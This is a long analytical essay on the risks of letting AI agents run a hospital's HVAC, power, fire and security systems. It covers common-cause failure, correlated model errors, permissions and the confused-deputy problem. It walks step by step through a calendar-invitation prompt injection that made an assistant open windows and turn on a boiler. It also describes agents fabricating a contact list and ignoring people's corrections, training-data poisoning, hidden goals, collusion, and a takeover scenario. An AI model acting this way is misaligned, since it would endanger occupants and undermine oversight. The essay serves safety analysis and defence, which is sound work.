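Honeywell is testing the platform at six sites, including Nvidia's headquarters, a hotel in Dubai and a shopping centre in Singapore, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). Honeywell has equipment at more than 300,000 sites. It also plans to unveil a new version of its Niagara software in early 2027, which would connect HVAC, fire, security, access control, lighting and energy systems from any manufacturer, according to Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026). These include all four of the hospital's domains.

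Other products do less. In September 2026, Trane announced an AI that helps adjust the set points of a chiller plant, which keeps it within one domain. R-Zero's product combines data from building management systems and occupancy sensors to find energy savings (Climate Control News, *Adding AI layer to BMS*, 2026). The company signed up 5.5 million square feet of buildings in about three months, and its markets include healthcare. AI that reads data from several domains is therefore already on sale, but Honeywell is still holding back AI that acts on several by itself.

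### One decision-maker as a common cause

Suppose the hospital goes further than any of these companies and lets one AI run all three layers that protect the battery room: the automatic cut-off, the alarm that calls staff, and the gas suppression. When the layers failed independently, the expected frequency of an uncontrolled fire was 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose a fault in the AI disables all three layers in 1% of the cases where the battery overheats. For example, the AI might assume a sensor labelled "BR-TEMP" is in the boiler room when it is in the battery room. It would then treat 60°C as normal, leave the battery connected, dismiss the alarm and not release the gas.

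If c is the chance of such a joint failure, the number of fires a year is:

0.1 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01)

With c at 0.01, the result is about 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. Fires become about a hundred times as frequent.

Nearly all of this risk comes from c. If the AI also made each layer ten times as reliable, the total would still be about 0.001. Fires at the hospital would more than double unless c were about one in 10,000 or lower.

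It would be hard to show that c is so low. By a standard statistical rule, the hospital would need about 30,000 test overheatings without a joint failure to be 95% confident. Published tests of building agents are much smaller. In *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents*, He and Jazizadeh (2025) gave a home-energy agent 120 requests. It was 86% accurate on those that involved controlling devices. Even a perfect score on 120 requests would only rule out a failure rate above about 2.5%. A simulator could run 30,000 overheatings, but it would include only the faults its designers had thought of.

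Keeping one layer away from the AI avoids most of the increase in fires. If the gas suppression has its own detector and controller, a joint failure of the other two layers causes a fire only when the suppression also fails. Fires then occur about 0.00002 times a year, which is twice the original frequency rather than a hundred times.

An AI can also become a common cause of failure without running any safety equipment, for example by sorting alarms. Venkatarayalu said that 90% to 95% of alarms in the security and access system at Nvidia's headquarters were false, and that eight or nine people per shift cleared them. Honeywell trained a language model to separate real alarms from false ones, and reports up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts from the building management system. Staff can open each alarm and mark whether they agree with the model. The reduction is useful, but it doesn't measure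 how often the model dismisses a real alarm.

If the hospital's agent both set the cooling and sorted the alarms, one misread label could lead it to overheat a battery and then hide the warning. The hospital could not then count the alarm as independent protection against overheating.

Nobody has measured c in a building, and the 1% is invented, but there are reasons to take shared mistakes seriously. Neubauer and colleagues describe a model that labelled HVAC faults almost perfectly but could still give the wrong cause, and a system whose recommendations varied from one run to the next. A misread label would affect all three layers at once, but random variation need not, so it is less dangerous here. Dividing the work among several agents would help only to the extent that they made different mistakes.

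### Instructions that cross from one domain to another

An ordinary controller uses only the inputs its designers gave it. A language model puts everything it reads into one context, the text it uses to decide what to do next, so something it reads for one job can change how it does another.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed this with Google's Gemini assistant, using their own accounts and household devices. One of their attacks worked as follows:

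1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for Gemini.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings.
3. Gemini's calendar agent fetches the title, and the instructions enter the conversation.
4. After the victim types an ordinary reply, Gemini uses its home-control agent to open the windows.

The researchers turned on a boiler in the same way. A calendar cannot control windows or boilers, but the assistant had access to both the calendar and the home controls. The study calls this *automatic agent invocation*, in which one agent reads the malicious text and another carries out the action.

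The study covered 14 scenarios and rated each by combining its likelihood with the harm it could do:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user, producing toxic content |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
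| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the 14 are rated high or above, which is 71%, though the paper reports 73%. The windows scored higher than the boiler partly because a burglar could climb in through them. Most attacks scored "very likely" because they needed only a laptop, moderate computer skills and the victim's email address. These scores are the researchers' judgements about what an attacker could do, not counts of real attacks.

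Nassi, Cohen and Yair told Google about the attacks in February 2025 and agreed to wait 90 days before publishing. In its response, which they reproduce on the study's website, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video. Google still treated them as urgent, and it now requires users to confirm risky operations, including those that control devices or cross from one application to another. It also improved its filters for suspicious links and malicious instructions, then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held.

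Nassi and colleagues estimated that their proposed defences would lower the risk of the window attack to medium and that of the boiler attack to low. One defence prevents the assistant from launching another agent after reading outside material. They based the estimate on how much skill, equipment and time an attacker would need with the defences in place, rather than on a test.

In the hospital, the agent might read a supplier's email to find out when to open the loading bay. If the email also contained an instruction to raise the battery room's set point, the agent might obey it. The HVAC network would receive only an ordinary set-point change from an authorised account, not the email. The attack would work because the agent has more access than it needs to schedule a delivery.

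Text written without ill intent could cause a similar mistake. During a fire drill, the fire safety officer might write in the log that staff should ignore basement alarms until 4 p.m. The agent could wrongly apply this to a high-temperature alarm from the batteries, even though the fire officer and the facilities engineer had both done their jobs correctly.

This mechanism has the strongest evidence of the five, because text from a calendar caused an AI to operate real equipment in a test. But the test used a home assistant built on early-2025 models, so it does not show how often such an attack would succeed against a current building agent. Few of the HVAC designs that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed checked where their input came from or guarded against injected instructions.

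### A shared objective can spend safety margins

Separate teams often leave slack in their systems. A facilities engineer may keep the battery room cooler than the rules require, while an electrical engineer keeps more charge in the batteries than the operating theatres need. An AI that manages both systems to save money has a reason to use that slack.

A small linear programme shows why. This is a method for finding the best value of a quantity when both the quantity and the limits on it are linear. Suppose the agent wants to buy less power from the grid for one hour on a hot afternoon. It can cut the cooling by x kilowatts and draw y kilowatts from the batteries, so it maximises:

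x + y

Less cooling warms the batteries, and so does drawing power from them. The agent must respect two limits, and neither x nor y can be negative:

- **Battery temperature:** 25 + 0.1x + 0.05y ≤ 32 (°C)
- **Emergency reserve:** y ≤ 60 (kW)

Drawing a kilowatt from the batteries warms them half as much as cutting a kilowatt from the cooling. The agent therefore draws as much as it can from the batteries, 60 kilowatts, which warms them by 3°C. It uses the remaining 4°C to cut the cooling by 40 kilowatts. This saves 100 kilowatts but leaves both the temperature and the reserve exactly at their limits.

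Suppose a fault elsewhere makes the batteries supply another 10 kilowatts. The table compares the agent's plan with one from cautious separate teams and one from an agent whose limits include a margin of 2°C and 10 kilowatts.

| | Separate teams | One AI | One AI with written margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling cut | 20 kW | 40 kW | 25 kW |
| Drawn from batteries | 30 kW | 60 kW | 50 kW |
| Total saving | 50 kW | 100 kW | 75 kW |
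| Temperature before the fault | 28.5°C | 32°C | 30°C |
| Temperature after the fault | 29°C | 32.5°C | 30.5°C |
| Battery power after the fault | 40 kW | 70 kW | 60 kW |
| Limits broken | None | Both | None |

One disturbance breaks both a cooling limit and a power limit because the agent had left no margin in either domain. This can happen with other numbers too. If a linear programme with n non-negative settings has an optimum, it has one at which at least n limits bind, meaning they have no margin left. Some of these may be harmless, such as a fan's minimum speed of zero. But an objective that covers more domains can remove the margin from more of their safety limits at once.

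The remedy in the last column reduces the saving by 25 kilowatts and works only for margins that somebody has written down. If the facilities engineer habitually cools the battery room before a long operation but never records this as a limit, the agent has no reason to preserve the habit.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a similar process in human organisations in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes people towards the boundary of safe work. If a system has several defences, losing one usually has no visible effect, so people in different departments can each remove a safeguard without knowing that others have too. An ordinary disturbance then causes an accident. This drift tends to take people months or years, but optimisation software can reach the boundary in one calculation.

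Jean Carlson and John Doyle found a related weakness in systems optimised against known disturbances. They called it *highly optimized tolerance* in a 1999 paper of that name. In one of their models, a designer plants trees on a grid and leaves gaps as firebreaks. The designer knows where sparks usually land, so the best layout has many firebreaks there and large unbroken stands where sparks are rare. This layout produces more timber than a random one and usually loses few trees, but if sparks start landing in the large stands, the fires can be huge.

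The hospital's agent could make the same kind of tradeoff. If it tuned the building to ten years of weather and power records, it might handle familiar faults better than the separate teams did. But a fault missing from the records could do more damage, because the agent would have had no reason to keep spare capacity for it.

A conventional optimiser with the same objective would reach the same corner, and a language model might not optimise as exactly. The mathematics doesn't apply to every objective, since one that rewards staying well below the temperature limit would keep a margin.

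There is little evidence from real buildings. In the best-known pilot in Neubauer and colleagues' review, a language model adjusted an office's heating and cooling for about seven and a half weeks and cut energy use by 47.9%. That figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from reducing waste and how much from reducing safety margins. At Nvidia, Honeywell's agents found that many zones ran their heating to the same standard all year, whatever the weather. Stopping that would probably cut waste without making the building less safe.

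### Integration becomes cheap

Some systems are separate only because connecting them is expensive. The hospital's door controllers and chillers might come from different manufacturers, use different protocols and give their sensors unrelated names. If a contractor quotes more for connecting them than the hospital would save, they stay separate. The separation still keeps a fault in one from reaching the other, even though nobody chose it as a safety measure.

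Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that language models are removing this barrier between digital services. A model can work out that two differently named fields mean the same thing and write the code to translate between them. If a service has no interface for other programs, an agent can operate its screens as a person would. On WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites, the best agents completed about 9% of tasks in March 2023 and 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people.

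Marro and Torr conclude that agents make connections between services cheap to build and effectively unavoidable. They welcome this because companies often refuse to connect their products so that customers won't leave. They also warn of new risks. An agent may match the wrong fields and silently corrupt data, and many processes may come to depend on its code without anyone noticing.

The same costs have kept building systems apart. Neubauer and colleagues report that connecting a building's systems often costs more than it is expected to save, partly because engineers have to decipher the sensor names in each building. Language models can already suggest what the names mean, though people still need to check them. The reviewers also expect the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, to reduce the work further. R-Zero's rapid growth suggests that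 customers want such connections when they don't have to replace equipment, though it is unclear from the company's account how much of that growth is due to language models.

Suppose the hospital's door software isn't connected to anything else, and a receptionist changes the schedules by clicking through its screens. To save time, the hospital gives its agent the receptionist's account. The agent can now coordinate the doors with the cooling, even though the manufacturer never built an interface, no engineer reviewed one, and the network diagram still shows the two systems as unconnected.

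A hospital would be wrong to rely on incompatibility for protection, because nobody designed or tested it as a safeguard, and an intruder with the receptionist's password could always have used the same screens. But unlike a gateway, this accidental barrier has no owner who must approve changes to it, so it can disappear without anyone having to decide whether the hospital needed it.

Tests and products support the claim that integrating ordinary software is getting cheaper. The claim that this has removed useful protection from a building still rests only on argument. It is also limited, because an agent cannot click through a screen it cannot reach. A real air gap therefore still works, and a data diode that only lets data out still blocks the agent's commands.

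### Teams merge and skills fade

Under organisational separation, the facilities engineer has to ask the head of security to open the basement doors, and the head of security can question or refuse the request. If the agent schedules both the repair and the door opening, nobody has to make that request. The hospital may then decide that one operator can supervise all four domains.

Companies sell these products partly to help with staff shortages. The head of Honeywell's building automation business told customers that they were managing more complex buildings "often with fewer skilled resources", Climate Control News reported. If an AI clears most of the false alarms, a building may no longer need eight or nine people per shift to handle them. This frees those people from tedious work, but the building may also lose some who could recognize a real alarm.

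In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation turns operators into monitors who must still take over when it fails. They then face the hardest situations with less practice than before. Marro and Torr argue that language-model agents make this problem worse because the agents often work without clear records of what they did or a clear procedure for calling a person.

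Honeywell lets operators override its agents at any time, but an operator who takes over may not know how to run the system by hand. Suppose the hospital's agent crashes during a power cut, two years after the night shifts for cooling, security and power were merged into one. The remaining technician knows the chillers well but has never switched the operating theatres to emergency power by hand. Even though the manual switch works, the technician may need half an hour to find the instructions.

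A shared operator can also be a common cause of failure. If one tired person approves the agent's requests for all four domains, inattention can let a mistake through in each. Requiring confirmation, as Google now does, protects less when the same person has to confirm hundreds of routine requests a night.

Bainbridge's argument is about automation in general, and nobody has yet measured well how quickly building staff lose skills when they work with AI agents. The hospital could avoid the loss by keeping four people in charge of the four domains and having them practise running the building without the agent, but that would use up some of the savings that made the agent attractive.

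### What an AI that sees every domain can add

The best argument for joining the domains is that separate teams can miss hazards that cross their boundaries. An AI that reads both power and HVAC data could notice, before the first power cut, that the hospital's chillers would stop just as its batteries warmed up.

In the linear programme, for example, a facilities engineer who assumed that nobody was using the batteries could cut cooling by 70 kilowatts without exceeding the temperature limit. If the electrical engineer then drew the full 60 kilowatts, the batteries would reach 35°C, even though each engineer had stayed within the limit they were checking. That is hotter than the batteries would get under the AI's plan, even after the fault.

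In the Allegheny General Hospital fire, an AI monitoring everything could have read the control system's early printout and called someone before anybody reported smoke. Honeywell's Incident Command software has a similar purpose. It shows live building data, procedures and the locations of emergency crews on one screen.

In all these cases, the benefit comes from reading the systems' data together. The AI could warn the two engineers about the batteries without being able to change the cooling or the power. Neubauer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for HVAC. They consider some uses ready for trials, including finding information in manuals, cleaning up sensor names and explaining what a conventional controller is doing, all with people checking the results.

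The battery-room calculation shows how much safer this arrangement can be. Suppose the AI only advises the staff who respond to the alarm, and cannot affect the cut-off or the suppression. If its advice halved their failure rate to 0.05, uncontrolled fires would fall from 0.00001 to 0.000005 a year. If its advice were so bad that the staff failed every time, fires would rise to 0.0001 a year, which is ten times the original frequency but a tenth of the figure for an AI that runs all three layers and disables them in 1% of overheatings.

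This calculation assumes that nobody can persuade the staff to disable the other layers. A confident but mistaken summary might persuade a technician to shut off the suppression gas before entering the room. An AI that reads from several systems also gathers information an intruder would want, such as which doors are unguarded and which batteries are weak. In the Gemini study, the assistant leaked emails as well as opening windows. A read-only AI is safer than one that can act, but it still needs protection.

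The case for shared control is strongest when several systems must respond quickly to something their designers did not foresee. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents that plan how a chemical plant should recover from a fault. The agents test each plan in a simulation, and ordinary software then checks it against the plant's safety limits. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over, so the final safeguard remains outside the AI. The agents found valid plans quickly enough in simulations of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor, but were not tested on a physical plant.

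Slow responses limit the AI's benefit in buildings. Neubauer and colleagues found that the agents in their studies took seconds to minutes to respond, whereas some HVAC loops need a decision within a second or so. Simple automatic devices can handle hazards that develop that quickly. For slower hazards, such as a battery that warms up over several hours, the AI has time to call a person.

That leaves hazards that develop over a few minutes, especially at night when one technician covers the whole building. If the batteries overheated ten minutes into a power cut, an AI that could restart a chiller might prevent a fire before the technician reached the basement. But once the AI has found this hazard, the hospital's engineers can build a fixed connection that restarts the chiller when the batteries get too warm. The hospital then gets the faster response without giving the AI control of both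 systems.

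## Do separate AI systems limit the worst outcomes?

The example hospital could install four AIs, each with access to a single domain, instead of one that manages all four. An intruder who hijacked the HVAC agent could then change the cooling but not unlock the doors. However, the four would fail independently only if they made different mistakes, and experiments with programmers and language models show that separately developed systems often make the same mistakes.

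### The Knight-Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, most of them will almost never fail at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions do fail independently.

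Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all had the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

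Some parts of the problem were hard. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the computer's rounding. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes, so working in different places had not made them independent. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program, and that N-version programming could still be useful.

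*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents wrote 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake.

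Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But at least one group in twenty failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in the group share.

### Correlated errors in language models

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text and go through similar training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

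Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would share mistakes more often than random guessing predicts. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models, including some from 2026. They measured how similar two models' writing was by checking how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks.

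On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models therefore roughly halved shared failure above chance but did not eliminate it. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict shared failure, so two AIs whose answers look different may still fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure called error consistency:

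(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two hospital AIs each misjudge an overheating battery 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their error consistency is 0.5, and both misjudge the battery 5.5% of the time instead of 1%.

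Goel and colleagues' version of the measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour. By that measure, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Models that graded other models' answers also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If the hospital used one AI to check another, the checker might approve mistakes it would have made itself.

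In forecasting, the correlation is even higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every forecaster gets surprising events wrong.

None of these studies tested AIs that run buildings. Answering a chemistry question is very different from making a decision about a battery, so the exact figures may not apply to buildings.

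### What should the second system be?

Two agents that run on the same model offer the least protection. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs from a single model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 44% for groups from more than one model.

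Changing the instructions barely helped, even when the new ones asked for unconventional solutions. If the hospital gave four copies of one model different job descriptions, the copies would probably still have the same weaknesses.

Using different models helps, but not if it means using worse ones. In the same study, single-model groups of five solved 94% of problems and mixed groups solved 91%, perhaps because more of the single-model groups were made up of the strongest models. The hospital should compare how often each combination of models fails as a whole, as well as how different the models are.

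Using different models also can't fix a mistake in the instructions they share. If the battery manual gives a maximum temperature that is too high, an AI from any company may follow it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the same point about software specifications, and recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes.

The best system to pair with an AI may be a conventional controller. A thermostat has no training data and can't follow an instruction hidden in an email, so two of the main causes of AIs failing together don't apply to it. Nobody seems to have measured how often language models and simple controllers fail together, so this argument is based on how they work.

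The hospital could easily lose this advantage. The AI and the thermostat would still fail together if they used the same broken sensor, or if the AI could change the thermostat's set point. A programmable controller might also run software that an AI wrote, and the code experiments suggest that such software can contain the AI's characteristic mistakes.

### Failures between agents

Four separate agents would still need to exchange information, for example to stop the fans when the fire system releases its gas. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the resulting failures into three kinds:

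- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals work against each other.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people want them to compete or check each other.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates miscoordination with a hypothetical power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the substation is fixed and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout.

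The hospital could have the same problem if its power agent reported a battery as "isolated". The HVAC agent might conclude that the battery no longer needed cooling, even though a disconnected battery can still be hot.

Agents can reinforce each other's mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to plan an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed.

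Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The group included models from different companies, so using different models had not prevented the error from spreading. Reid and colleagues recommend recording where each shared file came from and using fixed message formats. In the hospital, the power agent could send separate fields for "disconnected" and "temperature" instead of the word "isolated".

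Even copies of the same model can come into conflict. In an experiment for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three Claude agents with incompatible instructions worked on one software project. The trade article *When AI Agents Clash* reports that the researchers warned of sabotage and escalation between agents in shared spaces. A hospital could create a similar conflict by telling its HVAC agent to protect the batteries and its power agent to cut the cooling bill.

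Testing each agent alone won't reveal these failures. Testing the agents together is better but still incomplete, because such failures, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory.

### One model in thousands of buildings

The hospital's HVAC agent may be well separated from the doors and fire alarm but still share its flaws with every other copy of the same model. If the vendor also uses that model to run the cooling in 5,000 other buildings, a bad update could overheat thousands of battery rooms on the same afternoon. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to depend on a few similar models because training a leading model is expensive.

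A faulty update to ordinary software has already caused damage on this scale. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one rule needed 21 input values but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. Earlier tests missed the fault because the rules used in them accepted any value for the 21st input.

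CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reported disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals examined. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed these with the hospitals.

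CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed Windows computers but not Macs or Linux computers, so using different operating systems did limit the damage. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages. An AI vendor could do the same by updating 50 buildings first and waiting a week before updating the rest. This would catch a fault that appears quickly, but perhaps not one that appears only in a heatwave. An AI that makes bad decisions may also be harder to notice than a computer that crashes.

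Many failures at once can do more harm than the same failures spread over time, because fewer places are left working to help the others. For example, if ten hospitals each treat 100 emergency patients a day and have room for 20 more, closing n of them on the same day leaves 100n − 20(10 − n) patients without care, or none if the result is negative.

| Hospitals closed | Patients to move | Spare places elsewhere | Patients without care |
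|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 5 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Suppose each of ten hospitals closes for one day a year. If they close independently, two closures rarely coincide, and about 5 patients a year go without care. If a shared update closes all ten on the same day, 1,000 go without care, even though the number of closures is the same. Simultaneous failures can also exhaust repair crews and spare parts.

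### Accident, hijacking and an AI's own aims

The worst outcomes that researchers discuss include the loss of power, water and communications across a country for weeks, and a permanent loss of human control over AI. No AI has caused a catastrophe like this. An AI might cause one in three main ways, and separation works differently against each.

Giving each domain its own AI works best against unintended mistakes, because a misread label in the cooling system can't directly unlock the pharmacy. It works poorly against mistakes that all the AIs share, and it doesn't stop one faulty update from reaching every building that uses the model.

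Someone might hijack an AI through a stolen password, a prompt injection or a flaw planted during training. Separate accounts force the intruder to break in more than once, but an injected instruction that works on one copy of a model will probably work on others. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single malicious image could spread through a network of up to a million simulated agents. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes another in which researchers tampered with a small fraction of an agent's training examples, and the agent then leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time. Other systems built on the same model would inherit the flaw.

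Using models from different companies would make these attacks harder, because the attacker would need a weakness in each. It would not help if one administrator's password controlled all the agents.

Training might give an AI a goal that its developers did not intend, and the AI might hide that goal until it had a chance to act on it. If each copy of the AI has access to only one domain, no copy can do much alone. But copies of one model might share the goal, and they might act together without exchanging messages if they all responded to the same public event. A different model could report the problem, but only if it noticed it and did not collude.

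It is unclear how often AIs would report each other. After a group of OpenAI's agents carried out an attack together, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* noted that there was no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the others. This is a reason to test whether one agent would report or stop another before counting it as a safeguard, though it doesn't show that the agents had a long-term goal of their own.

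A missing cable works against all three causes, because it doesn't matter why an AI tried to send a command.

### Many bounded services or one general agent?

The engineer Eric Drexler made an early case for separate AI systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Many writers had expected advanced AI to be a single agent that improved itself and pursued broad goals. Drexler argued that it could instead be a large collection of services:

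1. Developers usually build AI to do a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources.
2. AI research is itself made up of such tasks, so AI services could speed it up without any one system redesigning itself.
3. Together, the services could eventually do anything that a single superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services.
4. People could therefore get the benefits without building an agent that has broad, long-term goals.

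Drexler also thought that people could prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different designs, knowledge and tasks, and by having them check each other. People could still misuse AI services or choose to build a general agent, so he did not claim that the services would always be safe.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a response to earlier proposals for AI that only gives advice, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people would choose agents instead. In his view, agents are more useful to a business because they can act without waiting for a person. He also argued that they can learn better, because they can choose what data to collect and how to use their computing power. If an agent can cool a building more cheaply at 3 a.m. than an adviser that has to wake a technician, building owners have a reason to buy the agent.

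Developments since then partly support both views. As Branwen expected, companies are selling agents that take actions, and a single general-purpose model can now write software, answer customers and manage a calendar. But businesses often give each agent a limited job, which resembles Drexler's services. Reid and colleagues noted in a 2025 report that different departments tend to automate their work separately.

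Many of these services run on the same few models, which is the main problem for Drexler's argument. They look separate to users, but they lack the differences in design and knowledge that he relied on to prevent collusion. Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion could undermine safety schemes in which AI systems check each other.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how many separate AI systems could cause a catastrophe together. In his scenario, society gradually hands more work to AI, and some systems learn to seek influence because doing so helped them succeed in training. They behave well while people can still correct them. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes a few systems to fail. Their failures create unfamiliar conditions for other systems, which fail too. By then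 people depend on automation so heavily that they can't recover.

Christiano called this a correlated automation failure. It resembles the cascades physicists have modelled, except that the systems also fail together because training has given them similar flaws. He thought the collapse could happen without a single AI planning it, so avoiding one all-powerful agent would not prevent it.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists had long studied what happens when people delegate work to agents whose interests differ from theirs, and that this research had not shown that the losses become catastrophic when the agents are smarter. Carlier and Davidson answered in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that economists had rarely modelled agents much more capable than the people they work for. The research therefore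 gives little support to either side.

Later evidence supports parts of Christiano's scenario. Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, and Nogueira and colleagues found greater overlap on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones. They ran about twice as many tests with extreme inputs, which makes a correlation easier to detect and may explain some of the difference. If the pattern also holds for control systems, backup AIs would be least reliable in the kind of emergency Christiano described.

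The CrowdStrike outage is evidence that failures can be correlated, but people could recover from it because they knew how to repair the machines and most other computers still worked. Recovery would be harder if AI also ran the repair companies, the phone network and the power supply, and if few people remembered how to run them by hand.

Experts give probabilities for the worst outcomes. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, but warned that such numbers were imprecise and that his own changed from day to day. These estimates depend on judgements about how AI will develop, how widely people will use it, and whether they will still be able to manage without it. They can't be worked out by counting past cases, as the rate at which a valve sticks can.

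## Can permissions keep an AI agent within one domain?

Giving each AI agent a single control domain helps only if something keeps the agent within that domain. The usual safeguard is permissions, which are rules on what data a program may read and what actions it may take. With good permissions, the example hospital's cooling agent can't unlock a door even if someone tricks it into trying. Permissions protect much less against harm the agent can do through actions it is allowed to take.

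### Least privilege

The classic statement of least privilege, in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and gives powerful programs fewer ways to interfere with one another. Separating the systems in a building has much the same effect.

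Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to start from no access and list what to allow. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something useful, so people notice and complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps for years. They wanted the computer to check every request rather than remember an earlier answer. They also warned that anything several users share can carry information between them, which is a reason to be wary of one agent that serves four domains.

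Least privilege is easy to apply to a thermostat because its job never changes. An AI agent might cut the cooling in empty wards one night and investigate a hot server room the next day. If it permanently has the access for both jobs, it has more access than it needs while doing either one.

### The confused deputy

A program can also need a permission for one purpose and misuse it for another. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to any file in a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose the file where the compiler saved debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

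Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking the compiler's identity would not have helped, because it had permission to write to that folder. His remedy was a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants access to it. Users would have to supply a capability for the output file, and someone with no right to change the billing records would not have a capability for that file.

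An AI agent with broad access becomes a confused deputy when it reads text from outsiders. For example, a line in a contractor's report might cause the agent to unlock the hospital's basement, which the contractor can't do. The calendar invitation that made Gemini open windows worked the same way. An agent is also easier to misuse than the compiler, because the compiler took only a file name from the user, while an agent may treat any sentence it reads as a request for any action it can take.

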